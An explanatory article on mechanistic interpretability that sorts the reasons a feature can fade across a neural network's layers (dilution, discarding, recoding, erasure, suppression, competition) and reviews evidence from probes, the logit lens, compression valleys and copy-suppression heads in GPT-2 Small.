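# Compression or suppression: why features fade across a neural network's layers, and how activation patching can tell

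## What does it mean for a feature to fade, and what could explain it?

A feature fades when researchers measure it less strongly in a later layer of a neural network than in an earlier one. The term describes only the drop in measured strength, not its cause. A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of numerical steps arranged in layers, and the numbers that pass between layers are called activations. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a review is hostile. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's activations how it arrives at its outputs, often find that a feature is plain in the middle layers and faint or gone near the end.

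*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports a steep decline in how well phones, or single speech sounds, could be identified from the layers of a language model that takes in audio directly. At each layer, a small classifier sorted phones into 57 classes. Its macro-F1 score, where 1 is perfect, reached 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 by layer 24 and 0.08 by layer 48, still a little above the roughly 0.015 of a control with shuffled labels. These scores are consistent with several explanations. The model may have already assembled the sounds into words, so that phone identity was no longer needed, or a later layer may have removed that information or stored it in a form the classifier could not detect.

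Such a fall is often described as compression or suppression. In compression, a feature fades as a by-product of forming later states, and no component of the network responds to the feature by opposing it. In suppression, a feature fades or loses its effect because a component does respond by opposing it, and this response changes the output. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suggest that features which peak near the middle of a language model are "later transformed or compressed", and describe the last layers as a stage that suppresses irrelevant features. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, call a single late drop in a model's internal signals both "attenuation" and "suppression".

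The choice between "suppressed" and "compressed" matters because only "suppressed" suggests that the model holds information its output hides. If so, anyone who judges the model by its answers alone will misjudge what it contains.

### From token to prediction

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) examines the largest version of GPT-2, in which each vector holds 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 blocks before the output.

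*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between positions by taking something from the vectors of earlier tokens and adding it to the vector of the current one. The MLP handles each position separately. It passes the vector through many neurons, which are units that become active for particular patterns, and turns their activity into another vector. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes a component, which is a place where computation happens, from a feature, which is a variable that the activations represent.

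Both kinds of layer add their output to the incoming vector rather than replacing it. The vector at a position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. It follows, as Elhage and colleagues note, that information, once added, persists "unless another layer actively deletes it". Even so, a feature that has vanished was not necessarily suppressed, partly because of normalisation.

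Normalisation is a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a layer works on it. In the common design, which *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes out in full, one block does the following:

new state = old state + F(Norm(old state))

Here F stands for the attention and MLP computations and Norm for the rescaling. The layers therefore work on a vector of fixed size, while the sum outside them is not rescaled and can grow longer from block to block. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the same update that would considerably change the direction of a short vector has little effect on a long one.

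After the last block, the model normalises the vector one final time. It then multiplies the vector by the output matrix, a large table of learned numbers, to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 produces 50,257 logits at each position. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so a token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own.

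### Three measures of fading

Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the residual stream. If v is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction for "hostile review", and h is the residual stream at some position, then the projection v · h (the sum of the products of their matching entries) gives the amount of "hostile review" in h. On this measure, a feature fades when its projection is smaller at a later layer. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) measure features this way, taking their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations down into many separate parts. A projection can be raw or a share of the length of h, and one can fall without the other falling.

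A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. The researcher collects activations at one layer for inputs with known labels, fits the classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest. Researchers usually train a new probe for each layer. Fading then means that probes at later layers score worse, as with the phones.

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*, needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the state after an earlier layer, such as layer 12, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at that depth. If a feature corresponds to a token, such as the right answer to a question, fading means that the token's probability falls from one layer to a later one. The method cannot directly measure features that don't correspond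 to a token.

These measures can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a feature contributes 10 units to a residual stream of length 100, and many layers later it still contributes 10 units but the stream has grown to a length of 500. The raw projection is unchanged, but the feature's share of the stream has fallen from 10 per cent to 2. A probe at the later layer may still detect the feature just as accurately, because it can learn to multiply a small number by a large weight, provided that nothing else in the stream interferes along that direction.

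Lad and colleagues found that probes and the logit lens disagreed in real models. They trained probes to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences (the "bank" of a river, a "bank" that someone robbed). Probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave spread-out, uncertain predictions. Those predictions sharpened only in later layers, as probe accuracy fell. Whether a feature appears to fade can therefore depend on the measure, so a claim that it fades should name the measure used.

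### The rival explanations

Dilution is the form of compression in which a feature keeps its size while the rest of the residual stream grows, so the feature's share of the stream falls. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023) found that the length of GPT2-XL's residual stream grew by about 4.5 per cent a layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers the stream becomes nearly five times as long, so a feature of constant size would end with about a fifth of the share it started with.

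Compression can also lose information outright, which we call discarding. The network either maps inputs that differ in the feature to the same state or never copies the feature to the token position where the researcher measures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a minimal example, a code that stores two on-or-off features, f₁ and f₂, in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. With only f₁ on, h is 1, and with only f₂ on, it is −1. With both on or both off, h is 0, so neither a later layer that reads only h nor a probe of h can distinguish those two cases, even though nothing suppressed either feature. If each feature appears independently with a small probability p, both are on with probability only p², so a network may lose very little by using this code.

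A feature can seem to fade when a researcher looks at only one position. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a passage in which the words "when people say plasma" come up twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the logit lens at the position of that prediction ranked the word low until the last layers. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model had kept a usable representation of the word and retrieved it only at the end. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers of that position would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the word.

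Recoding is a change in how the network represents a feature. It makes a previously working method of reading the feature fail, although the information remains. Nostalgebraist describes an extreme version: a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the logit lens would produce nonsense throughout. Something milder seems to happen in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributes hard-to-interpret results elsewhere to "representational drift", the tendency of features to take different forms at different layers. A probe trained separately at each layer can follow a rotation, but it may miss a feature that has moved into a form too complicated for that kind of probe.

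In erasure after use, unlike in the previous cases, a component actively removes the feature. It does so after the feature has been used, and the output would be the same without the removal. Since layers can only add to the residual stream, the component removes the feature by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, and called it "memory management" because they thought space in the stream was scarce. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) proposes a formal definition of erasure and presents a case in a small four-layer transformer.

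Suppression has the same mechanism but a different result. A component responds to a feature by opposing it or its effect on the output, and the output would differ without that response. The component can write a negative copy of the feature into the residual stream, as in erasure, or leave the feature in place and lower the logits that the feature raises. A component that lowers a certain token's logit on every input, whether or not the feature is present, is not suppressing the feature because it is not responding to it.

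Competition looks much like suppression through the logit lens. In competition, the network raises a rival answer while the feature's own contribution to the output stays the same. The right answer still loses probability, because softmax divides probability among the answers according to their relative logits. For example, if the right answer has a logit of 4 and its only serious rival has a logit of 2, the right answer gets about 88 per cent of the probability they share. If later layers raise the rival to 6, that share drops to about 12 per cent, even though the right answer's logit is still 4. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) tracks a logit-lens ratio of this general kind, with a neutral value of 0.5, and finds that it falls as low as 0.08 in incorrect runs of the largest models. A ratio can fall because its numerator shrank or because its denominator grew, and we can't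 tell which happened from the ratio alone.

Last, an unread feature is still present, but later computation does not use it for the output in question. A probe may show no fading at all, yet the feature has no effect on the logits. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the final layer for trials where a model had answered wrongly. In one version of the task, the probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance rate. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) compared probes with answers in two audio models and found poor answers both where the probe score fell in later layers and where it stayed high. Evidently, a feature's fading and the model's failure to use it can each occur without the other.

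More than one of these explanations may apply to a single curve. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) studied how an image model represents objects' distance from the camera. It replaced the distance signal along one direction at layer 8 and tracked the effect through later layers. 76 per cent of the effect remained one layer later, and 18 per cent remained four layers later. The paper concludes that later layers partly overwrite the signal and recompute it from the full state, a process somewhere between erasure and recoding.

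### Two questions that sort the explanations

It helps to ask two questions about any feature that has faded. The first is whether a component responded to the feature by opposing it. If one did, the second is whether the output would have differed without that opposition. If none did, the second is usually whether the output would have differed if the feature had kept its earlier strength and form. For competition, the condition is instead that the rival had stayed weak, and for unread features, that a later component had used the feature.

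| Explanation | Did a component oppose the feature? | Would the output have differed otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | No | Only if a later layer needed the feature at its earlier share |
| Discarding | No | Only if the answer depended on the lost difference |
| Recoding | No | No, as long as later layers can use the new form |
| Erasure after use | Yes | No |
| Suppression | Yes | Yes |
| Competition | No, it raised a rival | Yes, if the rival's rise changed the answer |
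| Unread feature | No | Only if the feature bears on the answer |

Only suppression needs a yes in both columns, so one yes is not enough to establish it. A researcher may find a head that adds the negative of a feature, but the head could be removing something that no later layer would have used. A researcher may also show that the output would have been better with the feature intact, but the network could have merged two states it should have kept apart because it lacked capacity, without concealing anything.

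The table also shows why "compression or suppression?" is a poor question to ask about a curve, since several of the possible explanations are neither. Dilution and discarding are compression. Erasure after use is neither, because a component did oppose the feature but the output did not depend on that opposition. Competition is neither, because the feature's contribution never shrank, and an unread feature may not have faded at all. Recoding technically meets the definition of compression, but all the information is still there and the researcher's instrument no longer measures it correctly. Evidence against dilution therefore doesn't support suppression until the researcher has ruled out the other explanations.

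The boundary between competition and suppression is less clear than the table suggests. A component can detect the feature and respond by raising the logit of a rival answer. The feature's own contribution to the logits is then intact, as in competition, but this counts as suppression because the component is responding to the feature by opposing its effect on the output. If the rival would have risen just as much without the feature, it is competition.

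Writers sometimes call fading "benign", which here means only that nothing relevant to the output was lost or withheld. Recoding and erasure after use are benign in this sense. So are dilution and discarding when the output did not need the feature. Even when fading is benign, the model may give a bad answer for other reasons.

Suppression is not necessarily bad, and by definition it doesn't require an intention to hide anything. A component that weakens a wrong guess before it reaches the output is suppressing that guess, which makes the model more accurate. Whether a given case is worrying depends on what the feature was and what the output would have been without the suppression.

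Projections, probes and the logit lens record what happened in a run of the network, but the two questions are about what would have happened under other conditions. To answer them, a researcher has to change something inside the network and watch the output. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another.

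## Why do features fade even when nothing works against them?

Each layer of a network can work only with what the previous layer passed on, so whatever one layer loses is gone for all the layers after it. Information theory makes this precise with mutual information, written I(X; T), which measures in bits how much a state T reveals about an input X. The data processing inequality states that if each layer computes its whole state from the previous layer's state alone, information about the input cannot increase with depth:

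I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; T_L)

The same holds for information about any single feature of the input. If two inputs put layer 5 in exactly the same state, every later layer will compute the same output for both.

The inequality allows a layer to lose information but doesn't require it to. A layer that only rotates its vectors, for example, loses no information. The inequality also holds whatever causes a loss, since a head that writes the negative of a feature is still computing on the previous state. It therefore makes fading unsurprising but doesn't rule out suppression as the cause.

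In a transformer, the whole state is the residual stream at all token positions together. The inequality can fail at an individual position, because attention brings in information from earlier positions. In "The trophy is gold", the vector at "gold" initially contains nothing from "trophy". Attention can then copy information about the trophy into that vector, which increases the information at this position without adding any to the whole state.

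Information that is easy to use can also grow while the total information falls. Suppose a layer holds two random bits, and the feature is whether they differ. The two bits determine the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four possible cases right. If the next layer computes the answer and drops the two bits, the total falls from two bits to one, but a linear probe can now get every case right.

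Something similar happens in image networks. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, trained networks to report which of four directions a bird in a picture was facing. A linear classifier could read the direction from the first layer with 27 per cent accuracy, close to chance (25 per cent), and from the fourth layer with at least 97 per cent. The fourth layer can't contain more information about the picture than the first, so the intervening layers must have put the direction into a form that a linear classifier can use. Probe accuracy across layers, whether it rises or falls, therefore doesn't measure total information.

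### A dispute about compression during training

According to the information-bottleneck theory, a good internal state keeps as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the answer. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that a network first fits the data, that its layers then compress their inputs, and that this compression explains why networks do well on new examples. "Compression" here means that the information one layer holds about the input, I(X; T), falls over the course of training, whereas fading happens from layer to layer in a network whose weights stay fixed.

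Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented in 2018, that the second phase depended mainly on the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. The original experiments used tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and estimated mutual information by binning, which means sorting each neuron's outputs into intervals and treating all values in an interval as equal. As training pushes tanh outputs towards the two limits, more of them land in the same bins and the estimate drops. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has no upper limit, and networks that used it showed no such phase.

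Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. This happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a separate phase, and total information about the input could keep rising at the same time.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) raised a more basic objection. In a tanh network without randomness, different inputs almost always produce at least slightly different states, so the true mutual information cannot change during training. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs of the original experiment, it stays at 12 bits. The rises and falls in the published curves therefore had to be estimation errors, and the curves did flatten towards 12 bits as the bins got smaller.

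Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every neuron so that mutual information could really change. The noise made states that were very close together indistinguishable. Moderate noise hardly affected performance. On a digit-recognition task, networks made an average of 51 errors with it and 50 without. Mutual information now fell in some training runs, and its changes always followed how tightly the inputs of each class clustered together.

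Their smallest example is a single neuron with four possible inputs, three of which belong to the same class. If the inputs are equally likely and the neuron gives four clearly different outputs, it conveys 2 bits. If the three outputs for one class are so close together that noise blurs them into one, it conveys about 0.8 bits.

Clusters also formed in networks without noise, and the binned estimate measured this clustering. "Geometric clustering" therefore describes what happens in such networks better than "compression" does. Researchers continued to disagree about the phases. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists later studies that did report compression with ReLU, while *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found several phases that varied from layer to layer but no clear large-scale compression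 phase.

A feature can fade through clustering, even if no component detects and opposes it. Suppose a network sorts pictures by shape. A red square and a blue square belong to the same class, so training draws their states together, and the difference in colour shrinks to a small displacement within the cluster of squares. Goldfeld and colleagues found that clusters tightened in deeper layers, so colour would be harder to detect with a probe at each successive layer.

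### Untrained networks as a baseline

Features can fade with depth even before a network has learned anything. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a set of 100,000 images covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In a second set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify one feature while the others varied independently of it. They then froze these networks, along with untrained ones that still had their random starting weights, and trained linear classifiers to identify each feature from the upper layers.

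In the untrained AlexNet, colour could be read perfectly from the last convolutional layer, the final layer that scans the image for local patterns. In the letter images, both the large and the small letter could be read from that layer with over 60 per cent accuracy, against 4.3 per cent by chance. Accuracy then dropped for every feature through the fully connected layers that follow, though for the letters it was still above chance in the last layer before the output. These networks had random weights and no task, so the drop can't have been a learned response to any feature. Part of it may come from the width of the layers. Hermann and Lampinen narrowed the fully connected layers to 29 units for the shape, texture and colour images and 95 for the letters, and left the effect of width an open question.

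Training made the feature a network had to classify easier to read than in the untrained network, unless it could already be read with near-maximum accuracy. The other features became harder to read, though accuracy stayed above chance, and they still faded from layer to layer as they had before training.

A feature can fade even when it is useful. In one experiment, colour and shape both predicted the right answer perfectly. AlexNet came to represent colour almost perfectly, while shape became harder to read from two of the upper layers than it had been before training. A feature that fades may therefore still be relevant to the task, and the network may have relied on another feature that was easier to extract.

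A claim about fading therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline, to show how much fading the architecture produces by itself. If a probe's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent between two layers of a trained network, and from 90 to 55 between the same layers of an untrained one, training accounts for only 5 of the 40 points lost. The shuffled labels in the phone experiment are a separate control, used to measure what a probe would score by chance.

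Hermann and Lampinen call a feature "suppressed" when it is less readable in the trained network than in the untrained one. This comparison shows that training made the feature harder to read, but it doesn't identify a component that works against the feature when the trained network runs.

### Are the distracting birds suppressed?

The bird networks raise the same wording problem. They model an online game in which players see a group of birds and must indicate which way the central bird (the target) is facing. People respond more slowly and make more mistakes when the surrounding birds, called flankers, face a different way from the target. Jaffe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 75 players, using 25,000 of that player's trials. In each model, a seven-layer image network feeds a simulated race between the four possible responses, and the model learns to reproduce the player's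 choices and response times, including the mistakes.

A linear classifier could decode the flankers' direction with more than 90 per cent accuracy midway through the network. Accuracy declined in later layers but stayed fairly high. Jaffe and colleagues describe this decline as partial "suppression" of irrelevant information.

The evidence doesn't establish suppression as defined here, because a decline in decoding accuracy doesn't identify any component that responds to the flankers by counteracting them. These networks also have no residual stream to carry a feature forward automatically. Each layer replaces the state before it, so a feature fades whenever a layer passes on less of it.

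The link to the output is also weak. If removing flanker information protected the choice, models that retained less of it should have made fewer flanker errors. Jaffe and colleagues tested this across the 75 models, measuring retained information both by decoding accuracy and in single units. They found only one significant correlation with errors, for single units in the third layer, and none with response times.

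The angle between the directions that represent the target and the flankers was a better predictor of errors. From the fourth layer on, models in which these directions were closer to right angles had a smaller gap in accuracy between trials where the flankers agreed with the target and trials where they didn't. The flanker signal can remain in the network and do little harm if the directions are at right angles, but when they overlap, some of it leaks into the part of the state that determines the answer.

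Jaffe and colleagues also trained networks of the same design purely to give correct answers. These networks were no less accurate when the flankers' direction differed from the target's, although they gave their answers a lower probability. The flankers' direction was about as easy to decode from their last two convolutional layers as from those of the models of human players. This looks more like a feature the networks largely don't use than one they suppress. The evidence is only correlational, though, because nobody changed the angle inside a network to see whether the errors changed with it.

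### Dilution in a growing residual stream

A transformer's residual stream does carry features forward, but they can still lose their share of it. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length a, and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length b at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem the whole stream has length √(a² + b²), so the feature's share is

a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 3 and b = 4, the share is 0.6. If b grows to 40 while a stays at 3, the share falls to about 0.075. Once b is much larger than a, the share is roughly a/b, so the feature has to grow as fast as the rest of the stream to keep the same share.

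The share matters because layers read the stream only after normalisation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides each entry of the vector by the root mean square of all the entries (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), then multiplies it by a learned weight. Ignoring the constant and the learned weights, the result always has length √d, where d is the number of entries, so a later layer receives the feature at a strength of √d times its share. The layer may still be able to use a feature that is always weak, because training can give it larger weights for that feature. The formula also assumes that later layers write at right angles to the feature's direction. If they write along that direction, a changes too, and the fall in share is no longer due to dilution alone.

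Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that in the language models they studied, the average vector length of all tokens except the first began to rise at around 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, and then rose sharply. A feature of constant size at one of those tokens would make up a shrinking share of the token's vector over the same layers. Linear probes on a set of science questions scored best between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth and worse after that. Dilution can explain at most part of that decline, because a probe trained separately at each layer can compensate for a pure change of scale.

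### Compression valleys

The first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, behaves very differently. In the middle layers, its vector can become thousands of times longer than before because a few of its entries take on enormous values, called massive activations. Over the same layers, the model's state seems to collapse into very few dimensions and later expand again, a pattern known as a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues showed that the massive activations produce the valley.

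To measure the collapse, they put the vectors of all tokens at one layer into a table, with one row per token. They then found a set of perpendicular directions, choosing the first to capture as much of the rows' total squared length as possible and each later one to capture as much as possible of the remainder. If the directions' shares of the total are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ. It is zero when one direction captures everything and high when many directions have similar shares.

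The proof is short. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Now consider the direction in which the first token's vector points. It captures all of M, plus whatever fraction α of R happens to lie along it. The best possible direction captures at least as much, so

p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 500 others, its squared length, M, is 2,000 times R, the sum of the others' squared lengths. A single direction then accounts for at least 99.95 per cent of the total squared length, even if no other token points that way. The other directions share so little that the entropy must be low.

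Measurements on six models, using 7,500 mathematics problems, matched the theory. When the first token's length rose sharply, entropy dropped below 0.5 bits, and across layers the changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues then removed the source of this growth in LLaMA3 8B, which is what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. That token's length stayed within twice that of the others, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations built up in more than one stage, and the entropy valley disappeared completely only when they ablated every stage.

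Although the ablation gives good evidence of what causes the valley, a valley does little to show that any particular feature has faded. The proof doesn't depend on what the other tokens represent, since lengthening the first row of the table lowers the entropy even if every other row stays the same. The probes on science questions did best at roughly the depths where the valley lay. "Compression" in this literature describes the shape of the whole table, so a feature at another token can be perfectly clear within the valley.

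Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the start of massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7. The normalisation step before that layer's MLP gives the first token a much larger output than the other tokens, the MLP amplifies it further, and the residual stream carries the result forward. Shi and colleagues report a single starting layer across model families, which fits poorly with the several stages that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in two of their models. They also found that the enlarged vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so the direction that dominates a valley carries very little information about the text.

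### From particular words to general rules

Middle layers may also condense text by representing a general pattern in place of the specific words. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, tested this with short sequences that follow a rule. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA but have no words in common. They trained a probe to identify the rule from sequences in one vocabulary and tested it on sequences in the other. The probe transferred best in the middle layers. In the same range of layers, a similar probe had more trouble identifying a visible word.

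This pattern is consistent with the model condensing words into rules, and it appeared in five models from three families. However, the probes read only what each layer added to the residual stream, not the stream itself. A middle layer that adds little about word identity leaves in place whatever earlier layers wrote. The experiment therefore shows that what the layers compute changes, but the words may still be readable from the full stream.

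Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions of the updates that different layers of Qwen3-8B add to the stream. Outer layers tended to reinforce directions already there, while middle layers added more updates at right angles to earlier ones or pointing against them. An update at right angles to a feature dilutes it by making the stream vector longer but leaves the feature's raw projection unchanged, while an update pointing against the feature reduces that projection.

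## What does active removal look like inside a transformer?

Layers can only add to the residual stream, so if the stream contains 3 units of a feature's direction v, a component has to write roughly −3v to remove them. To do this reliably across inputs, the component has to read how much of the feature is present and write the same amount with the opposite sign. If it wrote −3v on every input, it would cancel the feature only where the feature's strength was 3, and would leave −3 units wherever the feature was absent.

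An attention head can remove a feature by adding its negative. The head computes attention weights that sum to 1 across the positions in the text, multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix M, and adds the weighted average of the results to the vector at the current position. Suppose training has produced a matrix for which Mv = −v. Leaving normalisation aside, a head that attends only to its own position then writes −3v when it reads 3v, and −5v when it reads 5v. An MLP neuron can also remove the feature if its input weights point along v and its output weights point along −v.

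The memory-management hypothesis of Elhage and colleagues suggests why a network might learn to actively remove information. A transformer has far more units that write to the residual stream than the stream has dimensions. In GPT2-medium, for example, 98,304 neurons write to a stream with 1,024 dimensions. Clearing out information that is no longer needed would make room for later layers.

### A head whose output later heads clear

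*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* tested the hypothesis in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a residual stream of 512 numbers. The paper defines erasure in three steps. One component writes its output to the stream, later components use that output, and an erasing component then reads it and writes a negative version back to the stream.

To track how much of a component's output survives, the researchers used the projection ratio:

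PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

Here b is the component's output and a is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream contains all of b, and 0 means it contains none. If b is (2, 0) and the stream is (2, 5), the ratio is 1. If a later component adds (−1.5, 1), the stream becomes (0.5, 6) and the ratio falls to 0.25. The ratio uses the raw stream, so growth in other directions doesn't change it and dilution can't explain a fall. Researchers can also replace a with another component's output, and a negative ratio then means that part of that output points opposite to b.

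Head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2, counting from zero) stood out on 300 random text samples. The ratio for its output stayed near 1 through layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they removed a median of about 91 per cent of it.

To test whether the six heads would have written in that direction anyway, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that these heads multiply by M. They left the heads' attention weights unchanged, and every other component still received L0H2's output. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal was a response to what L0H2 had written. The ratio still fell in later layers, which suggests that other components also contribute to the removal.

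A component therefore opposed L0H2's output, but it is less clear whether it was erasing that output after use or suppressing it. The researchers measured how blocking the removal changed the residual stream, but not how it changed the model's predictions. They also did not establish what L0H2's output is for. An earlier write-up notes only that the head resembles ones that carry information about position, and leaves to future work whether later layers reuse the cleared space.

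The predictions might have changed if L0H2's output had survived to the last layer. That output happens to line up with the output-matrix directions of certain tokens, such as "bottom" and "Church", so it would have raised those tokens' logits whatever the text was about. By the definitions used here, heads that prevent this are suppressing something, even if they only clear away a by-product.

### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

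Because the final residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate what each component's output adds to each logit. They take the output, rescale it as the final normalisation would, and multiply it by the output matrix. This method, called direct logit attribution, resembles the logit lens but applies to one component's output instead of the whole stream.

Direct logit attribution is misleading when a later component cancels an earlier one. Suppose L0H2's output adds 1 to the logit of "bottom" and the six erasing heads together subtract 0.9. The method attributes a large positive effect to L0H2 and negative effects to the other six, although the net effect is only 0.1. If "bottom" is the correct answer, a researcher could easily mistake the six heads for ones that suppress it.

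This cancellation was common in GELU-4L. The researchers calculated how much each head contributed to the gap between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 text samples. L0H2's contributions had a correlation of −0.70 with those from the part of the erasing heads' output that depended on L0H2. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

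The researchers also wrote prompts on which direct logit attribution would give L0H2 undeserved credit. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L predicts "bottom", and the method gives L0H2 a sizeable share of the credit. When the researchers replaced the heads' inputs with unrelated text, L0H2's score hardly changed, while the scores of the other heads with high attributions changed a great deal. L0H2 therefore can't be computing the answer from the sentence.

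The paper recommends using activation patching alongside attribution, and testing many prompts with different right answers so that constant contributions of this kind average out. Its evidence comes from a single head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The evidence for suppression is much stronger for one head in GPT-2 Small, head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7). In *Copy Suppression* (2024, first released in 2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues set out to explain what this head does across ordinary text. Earlier researchers had found "negative heads" like it in narrow tasks, where they consistently made the right answer less likely.

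Take the phrase "All's fair in love and". The process has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict that the next word is "love", copying it from earlier in the phrase.
2. At the word "and", L10H7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the place where "love" appeared.
3. L10H7 writes against the direction that "love" has in the output matrix, which lowers the logit of "love" and makes "war" more likely.

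McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps by examining the head's weights. They took a vector representing a prediction of one token, fed it to the part of the head that computes attention, and measured how well it matched every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72 per cent of tokens, the best match was the predicted token itself. They then calculated what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of" and "the". When the head attended strongly to a token in real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78 per cent of cases.

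To find out how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for, they removed everything else it does. At each position they kept only what the head drew from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit, and replaced the rest of the head's output with averages. They measured the resulting change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

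share explained = 1 − (divergence with the reduced head) / (divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

The procedure preserved 76.9 per cent of L10H7's effect when McDougall and colleagues measured it with KL divergence, but only 45 per cent when they used the absolute change in loss. Loss is the penalty a model receives for giving the actual next token a low probability. The same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though less than it did for L10H7. The result is good evidence that copy suppression is L10H7's main role, but it doesn't show that the account is complete.

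Lowering a likely word's probability can improve a model because confident mistakes produce a high loss. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that a repeated word is right 60 per cent of the time and that one other word is right otherwise. A model that gives the repeated word a probability of 95 per cent has an average loss of about 1.23. Lowering that probability to 60 per cent reduces the average loss to about 0.67, even though the model is now less confident when the repeated word is right.

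Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 made the model less overconfident, while most other heads made it more so. The head lowered loss on average but hurt predictions on almost as many tokens as it helped. If a story mentions John and Mary and continues with "Mary gave a drink to", the right next word is "John". L10H7 makes "John" less likely here too, though not by enough to change the prediction. On a test of only such sentences, the head looks purely harmful, which explains why the earlier findings were puzzling.

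L10H7 meets both conditions for suppression. It responds to the prediction of a repeated word by writing against it, and the model's output changes when researchers ablate the head. The head suppresses the prediction but leaves the information that the word occurred, because "love" is still represented at its earlier position in the text. The head's response also disappears if researchers ablate the components that do the copying. This is one source of self-repair, a network's tendency to compensate for damage.

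It is still unclear why training produces these heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that they may form to reduce overconfidence or to correct naive copying. They may also counteract a tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the heads also appear in models with separate matrices. The researchers found copy suppression in Pythia models with around 6 billion parameters and, in a weaker form, in Llama-2. In the John-and-Mary task, Llama-2's heads no longer divided clearly into those that raised the right name and those that lowered it. The researchers suspect that models with more heads spread the behaviour more widely.

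### Suppression neurons and residual sharpening

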